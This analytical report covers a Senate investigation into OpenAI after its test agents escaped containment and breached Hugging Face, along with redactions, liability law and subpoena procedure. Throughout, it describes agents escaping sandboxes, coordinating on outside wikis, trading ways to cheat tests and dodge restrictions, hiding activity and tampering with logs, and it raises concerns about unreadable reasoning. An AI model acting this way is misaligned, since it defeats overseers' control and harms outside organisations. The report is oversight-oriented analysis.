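The text of OpenAI's August report contains no marked redactions, such as black bars or notes that something has been cut, but the outside review contains many, all made at OpenAI's insistence or with its agreement. Hawley may have meant the review, or he may have used "redacted" loosely for anything OpenAI left out. The table lists the main gaps in OpenAI's documents and the outside review.

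| Missing information | How the documents treat it | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Details of how OpenAI trained and used the main model | Marked removal in the outside review | Intellectual property |
| Some figures on the scale of the tests and the agents' budgets | Marked removals in the outside review | Intellectual property |
| Most of the verbatim reasoning the reviewers wanted to quote | Thirty direct excerpts in the outside review, with paraphrases of others in curly brackets | Intellectual property |
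| Parts of the reviewers' method for estimating lost data | Marked removals in the outside review | Intellectual property |
| The main model's name | "IM1" in OpenAI's post, "HPIM" in the outside review, a description in the August report | None |
| The service where agents stored stolen material | "Organization 1" in the August report | None |
| The name of the other unreleased model active on July 19 | A description in the August report | None |
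| The number of agents involved | Silently absent from OpenAI's documents | None |
| Who handled the early warnings, and why they did not act | References to "an internal team" and on-call staff in the August report | A separate review is continuing |

For most of the marked cuts, the only reason METR reports is intellectual property. That is plausible for the training details and the budgets, since a rival could learn from them how OpenAI builds its models and how much computing power it uses. It is less obvious why protecting trade secrets would require cutting the quotations to 30, from more than 100 in the private version the reviewers gave OpenAI.

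The most serious omissions concern the main model's training. OpenAI discloses that the model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol and that it was trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. But readers would need to know more about how OpenAI made the model, and whether it used the model to help train others, to establish whether the same behaviour could appear in a product. The reviewers had no mandate to investigate the model's use in training others.

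The review opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the reviewers' conclusions. This is reassuring about the seven questions the reviewers answered, but it does not rule out unmarked cuts that they considered unimportant, and it does not cover subjects they never examined.

The code names do less harm. The main model never had a public name that would help an outsider, so "IM1" conceals little, but each document uses a different label, which makes the three accounts harder to compare. OpenAI does not explain why it withheld the identity of "Organization 1" while naming Hugging Face, Modal and JFrog. It may have wanted to protect a company whose own systems, it says, the agents did not damage. The reviewers gave a similar reason for leaving out some outside services, which they said nobody had yet publicly linked to the breach.

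The LessWrong post *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* objects that the August report includes almost no verbatim reasoning from the models and none from OpenAI's employees. The criticism about the models' reasoning is fair for the report itself, but the summary post OpenAI published the same day quotes more than a dozen short passages from the agents' reasoning traces.

The second half is a stronger objection. OpenAI describes what its agents did almost minute by minute, with times in UTC, but says very little about what its employees were thinking. It does not explain why the on-call staff let the June 27 run continue, whether the team that saw the message board in May told anyone, or who approved the restart on July 7 and what that person knew. These answers would not help a hacker or reveal how OpenAI trains its models, and the company could have given them without naming individuals.

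Outsiders cannot use CrowdStrike's work to fill this gap either. OpenAI says the security firm helped validate its key findings, but the August report includes nothing CrowdStrike wrote. OpenAI describes the firm as one of the experts retained to assist its lawyers. American companies often use this arrangement to keep an investigator's work confidential in litigation.

OpenAI's stated reason for saying so little about its staff is that the August report "focuses on the technical lessons". It was still reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and testing, and gave no date for finishing. It conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary post published the same day, it wrote that the signals "should have".

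## Why Hawley opened an investigation in September

*Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Hawley told Altman he was acting "in light of new, disturbing evidence". Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* identifies that evidence as OpenAI's own August report. In the two weeks between that report and Hawley's message to Altman, outside researchers had found OpenAI's agents on websites the company had never mentioned, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone.

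### The German wiki and the other sites

On September 4, Reuters revealed that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German website in the spring and used it as a bulletin board. The site, DseWiki, is a largely dormant wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher, came across it in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity. Seetharaman and Satter report in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that the pair found more than 15,000 edits. The agents had traded ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing.

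About half the agents used names that suggested OpenAI, such as "OAIResearchMar26". Anyone could have chosen such a name, but server logs also pointed to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees visited the site repeatedly afterwards. OpenAI has since acknowledged the episode.

According to Willison's summary of the researchers' timeline, agents began posting links on DseWiki on May 24 and made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16. When they noticed a moderator deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". The activity stopped on June 22, apart from a short burst on July 1 and 2.

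Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people said that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look into the wider pattern, but colleagues, including legal advisers, had resisted. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false. It also said that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that breach.

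The researchers agree that a separate group of agents was probably responsible. Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that these agents had permission to use the web, while the Hugging Face attackers had to break out of a closed test environment. That difference is a fair reason to leave the wiki out of the August report, but it does not explain why OpenAI did not tell the public about it elsewhere. Thomas Larsen, one of the researchers' co-authors, said the company should have reported it immediately.

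Within hours of the Reuters story, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. On September 9, Nolan reported at least 12 further sites. A day later, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) said that the researchers had added 10 sites to their report, while a volunteer group called Swarmchasers counted at least 14 sites in all. Most of these sites hold only a handful of posts, and the volunteers could not trace most of them to any company. Agents therefore left messages on more than ten other sites, but it is not clear that OpenAI's agents wrote all of them.

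Much of the agents' activity there was minor. They made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help one another with tasks. They also exchanged more than 100 messages on simple text-sharing sites about a question on Iowa cancer statistics. Another researcher, Kenneth DeGraff, found that agents had collected access keys exposed online and used them to pull figures from an FBI crime-statistics site. The researchers stressed that the agents had got around limits on automated traffic and had not broken into a private FBI database.

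OpenAI made a more serious disclosure too late for Hawley to include it in his letter. On September 25, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that OpenAI had admitted its agents also targeted federal government sites.

### A resignation and a call for regulation

Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. On September 8 he announced his resignation on X. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives". Fortune (2026) counted more than 150 million views of the announcement within two days.

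Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but had locked themselves into a race because they trusted no rival to behave as well, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (making AI systems act as people intend) at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. Researchers had quit AI companies with warnings before, but it was much rarer for a senior employee who was staying to agree with one.

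OpenAI was also calling for caution that week. On September 6 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay that favoured slowing AI development through voluntary steps and binding rules. On September 9, the date on Hawley's letter, the company asked Congress for mandatory national safety regulation and endorsed four California bills, some of which it had previously declined to support. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer set out the request in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), calling for common testing requirements, independent assessment and clear incident-reporting rules that would apply only to the few companies building the most capable models. But on September 8 OpenAI had told reporters that it began training a model on August 28 that was significantly more powerful than Astra, its newest release.

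Lehane proposed that a company should have to notify the affected party promptly in writing when its model gets past another organisation's security controls without authorisation and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. This rule would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but it might well have missed the German wiki, where anyone could post without getting past any controls. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Reuters that the agents had also tampered with the wiki in what amounted to a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disputed this. The rule would require notice only to the victim, so the public could still learn nothing. Lehane separately called for federal reporting of other serious incidents, but OpenAI had not yet defined which ones.

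### Whether continuing the tests was reckless

Hawley called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing its tests after it had noticed its models misbehaving, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. In law, recklessness generally means knowingly taking a serious risk, while negligence means missing a risk that a careful person would have noticed. Hawley's letter did not have to meet a legal test, but the difference matters for OpenAI's defence.

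OpenAI's defence is ignorance. It wrote in its August summary that when the tests resumed in July, the wider implications of the message board and the internet access "were not yet understood". If that is true, it largely answers a charge of recklessness, but it is a much weaker defence against a charge of negligence, because a careful company might have understood those implications.

OpenAI's defence is most believable for late May, when an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access. The earliest incidents that month had come from ordinary training runs, including one in which an agent was stuck on a spreadsheet task because it could not open the links. Someone who saw an agent leave a note for others in that setting could have thought it was merely curious. The internet access should have worried the team more, because OpenAI lists uncontrolled outbound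 traffic among the risks its controls were supposed to prevent. The team should have reported the failed control to the people responsible for it, though halting all testing was probably unnecessary.

The June 27 decision is much harder to defend. By then the agents were working on ExploitGym. The alert concerned a port sweep, in which a program tries one network connection after another to find a way in. OpenAI's responders found that the agents were using the package service as a "network pivot", a machine an intruder uses to reach others. They let the run continue, and agents kept control of the service for another week.

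OpenAI's claim that its leaders were unaware does not excuse this decision, because the responders who made it knew about the message board. They may have had an innocent reason, since an agent scanning a network during a hacking test looks much like an agent following instructions, and the activity they had traced was inside OpenAI's own systems. But the agents were supposed to hack only within the test, and the responders could see that the agents had left it. On the public evidence, Hawley's word applies best to this decision.

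In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the package service before restarting the tests. This response addressed flaws in the software but not the agents' behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that the agents that built the next message board ran on a model that had trained while the earlier board and the unintended internet access existed. Wiping the earlier board did not remove what the model might have learned from it.

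The Next Web concluded that Hawley's charge was "not speculative" because the evidence came from OpenAI itself. It cited the May observation and the July restart but left out the June 27 alert, which is the strongest evidence of the three.

The German wiki may also undermine OpenAI's defence. Willison presumed that the agents' activity stopped on June 22 because OpenAI had shut them down. If so, somebody at the company had dealt with agents using an outside website as a message board five days before the June 27 alert, which makes it harder to believe that nobody understood what such a board meant. But the agents' run may simply have ended, and the people who spoke to Reuters said only that officials had learned of the wiki "weeks" before September. OpenAI's internal messages from June could show whether anyone at the company knew about the wiki then.

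### The 10% figure

To show why the matter was urgent, Hawley wrote that "three Anthropic researchers" had that week publicly put the chance of AI killing all human beings within a decade above 10%. They were Coxon, Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes all three, and only one of them gave a figure:

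- Coxon wrote that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. He gave no probability, and he had already resigned.
- Hubinger wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.
- Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", perhaps within a few years, and that senior employees tended to be more worried. He gave no probability and said he was speaking for himself.

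Hawley therefore attributed one man's estimate to three people. All three did say the danger was real, so he did not reverse anyone's meaning, but he made a personal guess look like a shared finding. A senator asking a company for precise answers should have quoted the estimate precisely. Haste may explain the mistake, since Coxon posted on Tuesday, September 8, and Hawley's letter is dated the next day.

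Hubinger's number is within the range of other prominent people's estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, and Elon Musk has gone as high as 20%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Nolan compares Hubinger's number with a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome. The answer rose to 10% when the question specified that people had lost control of advanced AI. The second question described a narrower case of the first, which cannot be more likely, so the wording evidently affected the answers. All these figures are judgements that nobody can check against a record of past cases.

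Some critics suspected that Anthropic was advertising the power of its products before selling shares to the public. Coxon had tried to prevent that suspicion by writing that his post was "not a marketing stunt". His resignation also makes it less plausible that his post was advertising.

The computer scientist Cal Newport made a more substantial objection in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. He does not believe agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. In his view, the danger comes from a narrow class of agents that developers equip with hacking tools, strip of safeguards and leave running for days without supervision. He argued that companies could stop building these agents at little commercial cost because customers do not need them. He pointed out that OpenAI had scanned tens of millions of records of ordinary coding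 agents at work and found no high-severity incidents.

Newport's description fits the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It fits the wiki agents less well, because they coordinated in secret and tried to avoid detection even though they were working on statistics questions. Olejnik likewise told Reuters that rogue behaviour might not be confined to hacking tests. But the wiki agents did far less damage, which supports Newport's view that tools and missing safeguards determine how bad the result is.

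The breach supports only part of the argument about extinction. It shows that a leading developer could not keep its agents within their limits or notice promptly when they escaped. Marks cited such cases, writing that models "from multiple developers" had hacked out of test environments and into real companies. The rest of the argument depends on assumptions about how capable future models will be and what they will do, which nothing in the Hugging Face records can confirm. Hawley could justify an investigation without those assumptions. He also asked what would happen if agents hacked into critical infrastructure, banks or utilities. That danger is much closer to what OpenAI's agents had done in July, and it is a natural concern for a subcommittee on disaster management.

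### Who is liable

"Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" Hawley asked Altman. American law has two main answers, and they would treat OpenAI differently.

To win a negligence case, the injured party has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Someone suing OpenAI over the breach could point to its admissions about the early signals it missed and the monitoring it had not switched on. But the best evidence of carelessness would be the internal messages of May, June and July. OpenAI holds those messages, so Hawley's demand for documents is connected to his question about liability.

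Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts apply this rule to defective products and to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The injured party still has to show what caused the harm but does not have to prove what the staff knew. A developer would have a reason to pay for better containment even if nobody could later prove it had been careless. But the developer might also give up useful safety testing, since the tests that reveal a model's dangerous abilities carry some of the risk.

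Hawley was working on AI liability before the breach. In September 2025 he introduced a bill to classify AI systems as products, so that users could bring liability claims for harm, according to *Senators demand answers from AI companies on how they're combating scammers*. As described there, the bill fits the Hugging Face case poorly, because Hugging Face was not using OpenAI's models when they attacked it, and the main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never sold. The rule on dangerous activities looks like a closer match because it protects bystanders, but a court would first have to decide that testing a model's hacking ability is dangerous enough to qualify.

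Hawley's other bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, deals with prevention. He and Blumenthal introduced it in 2025. *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, describes a Department of Energy programme that would require developers of advanced AI to submit information before deploying a system. The department would also collect data on the likelihood of incidents such as a loss of control. The programme would be more useful than OpenAI's voluntary reports, but the duty to submit information is tied to deployment, and the agents escaped during internal testing. If "deployment" means release to customers, OpenAI would never have had to submit information about the model that did most of the damage.

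On September 9, Lehane proposed testing, audits and incident reports but did not mention liability, so Hawley was asking about a subject that OpenAI had left out of its own plan for regulation.

### Blumenthal's letter and Van Hollen's request

Blumenthal wrote to Altman on the same day as Hawley. The two had sponsored a bill together, but they sent separate letters. Hawley focused on OpenAI's decisions before and after the Hugging Face breach. Blumenthal (2026) focused more on what else had happened, and he asked for answers by September 24, a week before Hawley's deadline.

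In the first of his seven questions, Hawley asked OpenAI to identify every incident in which its agents had escaped containment and done something unauthorised. He quoted an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". He also asked for a list of all the websites the agents had used to coordinate, when OpenAI had learned of them, and what the company had kept from METR and Redwood Research. He wanted to know when OpenAI had informed its Safety and Security Committee, which advises the board, and whether anyone had rejected the committee's recommendations.

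Two more questions are about Astra, which OpenAI had released on September 3. The company had disclosed that the new model was "less monitorable" than its predecessors. Blumenthal asked whether changes called "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" would make it harder to keep a record of the model's reasoning. These changes let a model do more of its work internally, without writing it out. The question is a good one because investigators had reconstructed the July attack largely by reading the agents' written reasoning, and OpenAI was relying on the same kind of text to prevent another. Lehane wrote that OpenAI now monitored everything Astra did, including its written reasoning, but this monitoring cannot catch reasoning that the model doesn't write down.

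Blumenthal was less careful about the wiki. He treated it as part of the same "rogue operation" as the attack on Hugging Face, although OpenAI and the researchers who found it both considered the two separate. He also said there were nearly 20,000 posts, while Reuters had reported more than 15,000 edits. His request for a full list of incidents does not depend on either point, and it is stronger if the cases were unrelated, because OpenAI's agents would then have misbehaved in more than one setting.

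On September 10, Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information that would let them assess the safety and risks of OpenAI's models, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Government specialists could examine technical records that would mean little to most senators, and OpenAI could show them material it would not want to publish. Van Hollen's request could complement Hawley's investigation but not replace it, because the public might learn nothing from such an arrangement and he was asking more about the models' risks than about who at OpenAI had known what.

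OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans answered the inquiries from Hawley and Van Hollen with a single statement. He called the breach an important moment for AI safety and said OpenAI had "published a detailed report on what happened". Hawley had just criticised that report for what it left out.

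## The sixteen questions and the document requests

Hawley asked OpenAI to answer 16 questions and provide related internal records. Kapko's article in the trade outlet CyberScoop links to a PDF of the letter, but the text of that PDF was not available for this report. Neither the article nor the reports by Axios, Reuters and the Associated Press reproduce the questions, so this section covers only the subjects that reporters described, not the wording or order of the questions.

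The reports also differ on the date. The letter is dated Wednesday, September 9, and the legal news service Law360 reports that Hawley sent it that day, but Kapko says he sent it on Tuesday. Wednesday is more likely, because Hawley cited warnings that Anthropic researchers had only begun posting on Tuesday. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News dates the start of the investigation to Thursday, September 10, when the letter became public.

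### What reporters said Hawley wanted

According to Kapko, Hawley asked for detailed internal communications, exhaustive technical information, and the reasoning behind OpenAI leaders' decisions and actions around the time of the hack. Axios reports that the questions cover the steps OpenAI took in response, and that he also wanted documents about the company's broader internal policies and procedures. The Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle mentions records of how OpenAI handles rogue AI activity.

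None of these reports gives a start or end date for the records. A request limited to July would miss the first signs of trouble in April and May, as well as the June 27 alert.

It also matters whose communications Hawley requested, because on-call staff advised letting the June 27 run continue. If OpenAI explained only its leaders' reasoning, it could answer truthfully without addressing that decision. The staff's messages from that day would show what they knew and whether they told anyone more senior.

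OpenAI had already published a good deal of technical information. At the Black Hat security conference in August, its presenters showed a slide of an agent's reasoning when it discovered that an account had administrator privileges, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). But the public has seen only excerpts that OpenAI chose or approved. OpenAI also has the fuller private version of METR and Redwood Research's review. A request for all documents about the incident would seem to include that version, though no report says that Hawley asked for it by name.

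Kapko reports that Hawley separately accused OpenAI of not giving the reviewers more details and resources, and quotes his remark that "they had limited visibility into the circumstances leading to the attack and its aftermath". He was right about the limited visibility, because the reviewers had almost no records from before July 7 and their terms excluded what happened after July 13. His complaint about resources is weaker, because OpenAI gave them free use of its models and twice invited them back.

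The internal policies Hawley requested could be more informative than OpenAI's published safety results. The Next Web notes that OpenAI reported its models' propensity to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when the safeguards used in its public products were on. Those safeguards were off during ExploitGym, so the result is little evidence of how OpenAI controlled the test. The relevant policies are those on who could run a model without safeguards, who had to watch it, and when they had to stop.

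Hawley wrote that, besides the Hugging Face breach, he would look into "growing allegations of the existential risk of new AI products", and his office put existential risk in the headline of its announcement. The press accounts do not specify which records he wanted on that subject. It is also unclear whether his questions about liability and about attacks on critical infrastructure are among the numbered 16.

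### The gaps The Next Web identified

The Next Web argued that OpenAI had published so much about the attack that the useful questions were no longer about what happened. It listed three questions of its own, not Hawley's, that still needed answers: why the tests restarted in July, who authorised the restart, and where the team that saw the message board in late May had reported it.

The August report only partly answers the question about the restart. It explains what OpenAI had repaired before approving new runs on July 7, but not why anyone thought the repair was enough.

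The Black Hat presentation makes that gap more important. According to Axios, the outage led to an internal investigation, which found that OpenAI's agents had compromised the service. If the investigators knew this by July 7, whoever approved the restart either knew that agents had broken out of their limits or had not heard from the investigators. Bad judgement about a known danger would call for a different remedy than a failure of communication.

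To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to say when its investigators first attributed the compromise to agents and who was told. It would also have to produce the approval for the restart, including any conditions, and say whether the person who gave it knew about the June 27 alert. For most purposes, OpenAI could give that person's job title instead of a name. Records from the time would be more useful than a new explanation from Altman, because people who know how the attack ended may misremember how serious the early signs looked.

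The answer to the late-May question may be that the team told nobody. OpenAI would then need to explain whether its rules at the time required a report. It has not published those rules, but its promise to write clearer ones on when staff must raise a concern suggests that they were unclear.

The Next Web considered all three questions answerable and thought OpenAI had made them harder to avoid by publishing the rest of the chronology. OpenAI's best reason for delay was its unfinished review of how staff respond when models misbehave. The review could justify withholding conclusions about individual employees, but OpenAI did not need to finish it to find out who had approved a restart two months earlier.

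## The October 1 deadline and what followed it

By early December, no reply from OpenAI to Hawley's 16 questions had become public. No deadline extension, delivery of documents, subpoena or subcommittee report had become public either. OpenAI may have answered privately, as companies often do. It had no legal duty to answer, because Hawley's letter was not a subpoena.

### The first reactions

In a September 10 statement, which Kapko and ABC News carried, OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to the "detailed report" the company had already published, but neither promised to answer the questions nor objected to them. OpenAI had responded to Casar in much the same way on August 31.

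Public Citizen, which had urged Congress in July to investigate the breach, welcomed the inquiry with reservations. Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step* (2026) called the inquiry "only a start" in the rest of its headline. That fits the group's July letter, which asked for "safeguards grounded in law, not promises grounded in goodwill". Hawley could find out what OpenAI had done wrong without requiring it or any other developer to change anything.

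The Next Web warned that such letters "frequently produce documents that answer nothing", but thought this one was worth watching because so much of the chronology was already public. However, outsiders can check a reply against that chronology only if someone publishes the reply.

### What a subpoena would have added

OpenAI could refuse Hawley's request, answer only part of it or ignore it, and no court could punish the company. Committee chairmen usually begin with a letter anyway, because it needs nobody else's approval and most companies would rather negotiate over documents than fight a senator in public.

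In its August subpoena, by contrast, the Alabama Attorney General's office (2026) wrote "YOU ARE ORDERED TO APPEAR" and cited a section of the state code as its authority. The subpoena defined "you" to include OpenAI's foundation, operating companies and subsidiaries, and their officers, employees and agents, which makes it harder for the company to reply that another part of the business holds the records.

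Hawley's subcommittee could have issued an order too, because the Senate's standing rules give subpoena power to standing committees and their subcommittees. In recent Congresses, the Homeland Security Committee's rules have required a subcommittee chairman to get the approval of the ranking member, the senior senator from the other party. The chairman may go ahead without it if the ranking member does not object within 72 hours, excluding weekends. If the ranking member objects, the subcommittee can authorise the subpoena by a vote. The chairman must also notify the leaders of the full committee and normally wait another 48 hours. If the committee has kept those terms, Hawley could not have acted entirely alone, but he would not have needed a vote of the full committee.

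Hawley might have found it easier to win over the Democrats than his own party. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's ranking member, argued at a hearing on September 30 that Congress could not rely on companies' voluntary commitments, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Kim's consent would have been enough. Without it, Hawley would have needed votes from Republicans who mostly stayed closer at the same hearing to President Trump's position that regulation should not slow the race with China.

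OpenAI could have challenged a subpoena on its purpose or on the subcommittee's jurisdiction. Courts require a congressional investigation to have a legitimate legislative purpose, so a committee cannot investigate merely to punish or expose someone. Hawley could have met that test easily, since he was preparing a bill on the same subject. The subcommittee's jurisdiction covers disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, and an intrusion into a startup's servers does not obviously fit. Hawley's best reply would have been to point to the question he had already raised about agents attacking banks, utilities and other critical infrastructure.

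CrowdStrike's work, which OpenAI had commissioned to assist its lawyers, could also have led to a dispute. Congressional committees have long claimed the right to decide whether to respect attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps legal advice confidential in court. But in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020) the Supreme Court remarked that recipients of congressional subpoenas have long been understood to keep that privilege. OpenAI would have had a respectable argument for withholding CrowdStrike's findings, but a much weaker one for withholding the on-call staff's messages of June 27, which were not requests for legal advice.

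### How the Senate enforces a subpoena

If OpenAI defied a subpoena, the full Senate would have to vote on how to respond, and it would have two main options.

It could refer the company for criminal contempt. Wilfully refusing to produce papers that either house of Congress has demanded is a misdemeanour, punishable by a fine and one to twelve months in prison. But the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it answers to a president who had just praised the AI companies' voluntary commitments. Even a conviction would not force the company to produce the documents.

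The Senate could instead ask a federal court in Washington to order compliance. A statute gives the Senate this option but not the House. The Senate's own lawyers bring the case, so the Justice Department cannot block it. Anyone who disobeyed the order would be in contempt of court as well as of the Senate.

Another subcommittee of the Homeland Security Committee used this second procedure against the classified-advertising site Backpage, which it was investigating over sex trafficking. The subcommittee issued its subpoena in October 2015. The Senate voted 96–0 in March 2016 to go to court, and a judge ordered the site's chief executive to comply that August, ten months after the subpoena. If Hawley had issued a subpoena the day after his deadline and met the same resistance, he could have expected a court order around August 2027. By then a new Congress will have reassigned the subcommittee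 chairmanships.

A subpoena can still be effective without a court enforcing it. The threat of a Senate vote gives a company a reason to negotiate, and OpenAI was asking Congress for legislation that September. But Hawley could not yet force OpenAI to produce anything.

### The law on a voluntary answer

Once OpenAI chose to answer, it had to be truthful. Under Section 1001 of the federal criminal code, knowingly and wilfully making a false statement to the government on a matter of importance is a crime, even if the speaker is not under oath. The maximum prison sentence is five years. The section covers statements to Congress in investigations conducted under the authority of a committee or subcommittee and in line with the chamber's rules.

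Hawley's chairmanship matters because the section is much less likely to cover answers to a senator asking only out of personal curiosity. He wrote as chairman and announced an investigation, so prosecutors would have a good argument that the section applied, though a defendant could dispute whether the subcommittee had properly authorised the investigation.

Prosecutors have used the section to charge someone over a voluntary written answer. In 2018 Michael Cohen, formerly Donald Trump's personal lawyer, pleaded guilty to lying about a Moscow property project in a statement to the House and Senate intelligence committees.

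The section also forbids concealing an important fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", but courts have generally required prosecutors to show that the defendant had a legal duty to disclose the fact. A senator's voluntary request does not by itself create that duty. OpenAI could therefore have ignored the question of who approved restarting the tests in July, but it would have risked prosecution if it had knowingly named the wrong person or falsely claimed to have produced every relevant record.

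A second law, section 1505, makes it a crime to "corruptly" obstruct a congressional inquiry, also with a maximum of five years in prison. A companion section defines "corruptly" as acting with an improper purpose, and gives withholding, altering or destroying documents as examples. Under this definition, it would be very hard to prosecute OpenAI for declining a voluntary request openly and on legal advice. Deleting the June messages after receiving Hawley's letter would be easier to prosecute. The state attorneys general had already told OpenAI in August to keep its records, so the company could hardly claim that it had not expected anyone to want them.

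These laws may encourage a careful company to say less. Its lawyers take little risk by sending a link to a published report, but they take a real risk by describing events that the staff remember differently. Hawley had a better chance of getting a detailed account by asking for records from the time than by asking for new explanations.

Hawley has pursued suspected false statements before. On July 16, 2026, he wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee he also chairs was investigating whether Meta had misled Congress and whether anyone had obstructed the subcommittee's inquiry into the company's dealings with China. His office published the letter in *Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta for Retaliatory Lawfare Treatment of Whistleblower* (2026).

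### Hawley's earlier document requests

Hawley had sent similar requests to technology companies in the previous year, and OpenAI had received one of them.

The first letter went to Meta on August 15, 2025, after reports that its internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "romantic" conversations with children. Senator Hawley's office published the full text in *‘Kids Deserve Protection’* (2025). Hawley told Meta to preserve its records and to produce five categories of documents by September 19, including every draft of the rules, the company's safety reviews and incident logs, and its statements to regulators. The last category covered documents sufficient to show who had decided to change the rules, when and why, and who had been told. The public still does not know similar details about OpenAI's decision to restart its tests.

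Hawley acted before Meta's deadline. That week he held a hearing where three parents testified about harm chatbots had done to their children. Zuckerberg declined to testify. On September 18 Hawley widened the inquiry to Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap, sent Meta a further request, and gave all five companies until October 17 to produce the records listed in an annex. *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office, reprints the covering letter.

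In that letter Hawley offered to discuss a confidentiality agreement for proprietary material. In his July 2026 letter to Meta he allowed the company to arrange redactions of its legal bills with his staff. If he made OpenAI a similar offer, intellectual property would be a poor reason for refusing to show the subcommittee the passages OpenAI had cut from the outside review. The company could still have asked Hawley not to publish them.

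No known public account describes what Meta, OpenAI or the other three companies turned over in 2025, or any subpoena that followed. The requests may still have succeeded, because companies sometimes deliver thousands of pages that a committee never releases. But the public learned very little from them. Its information came from the hearing, where parents and experts testified without Zuckerberg.

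The July 2026 letter to Meta offers another example of how Hawley follows up with companies. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Meta executive, testified to his subcommittee in April 2025 about the company's work with the Chinese government. Fifteen months later, Hawley was still pressing Meta by letter, with seven requests about its arbitration against her and a deadline of August 14. He accused Meta of trying to suppress testimony that Congress had sought, but he did not mention a subpoena.

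The comparison with OpenAI is limited because the earlier requests came from a different subcommittee and the chatbot inquiry concerned internal policies that the companies had not published, whereas OpenAI had already admitted most of the facts about the breach. Still, Hawley's record gave OpenAI little reason to fear a subpoena if it missed the deadline.

### The hearing on the eve of the deadline

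Hawley again held his hearing before the documents were due. The subcommittee met on September 30, 2026, for a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Hawley said he had invited Altman, who declined. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the company had received the invitation only on Friday, five days before the hearing. The spokesperson also said the company was "deeply engaged with Congress" and had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks.

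OpenAI had known about the investigation for three weeks, and another executive could have spoken about the breach, though five days is short notice for a chief executive and many would have declined. OpenAI said the dozens of meetings were about federal AI policy. They gave the company a chance to influence legislation without publicly answering questions about June 27.

The subcommittee therefore heard about the breach from outsiders. Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). By METR's counts, about 12% of them used the message board and about 7% took part in the attack. Painter described the attack as "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious goal. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide this, including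 by interfering with logs. METR could not explain why OpenAI's staff had acted as they did, because its agreement with the company had excluded that subject.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research, gave evidence about AI reasoning that people cannot read. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked him how far away AI systems were from communicating in ways people could not clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. Researchers studying an OpenAI model the year before had seen reasoning that was partly not in English and that they could not fully understand. He knew of no reliable solution. If later models reason in a form nobody can read, a senator could obtain every log of an attack without learning the motive.

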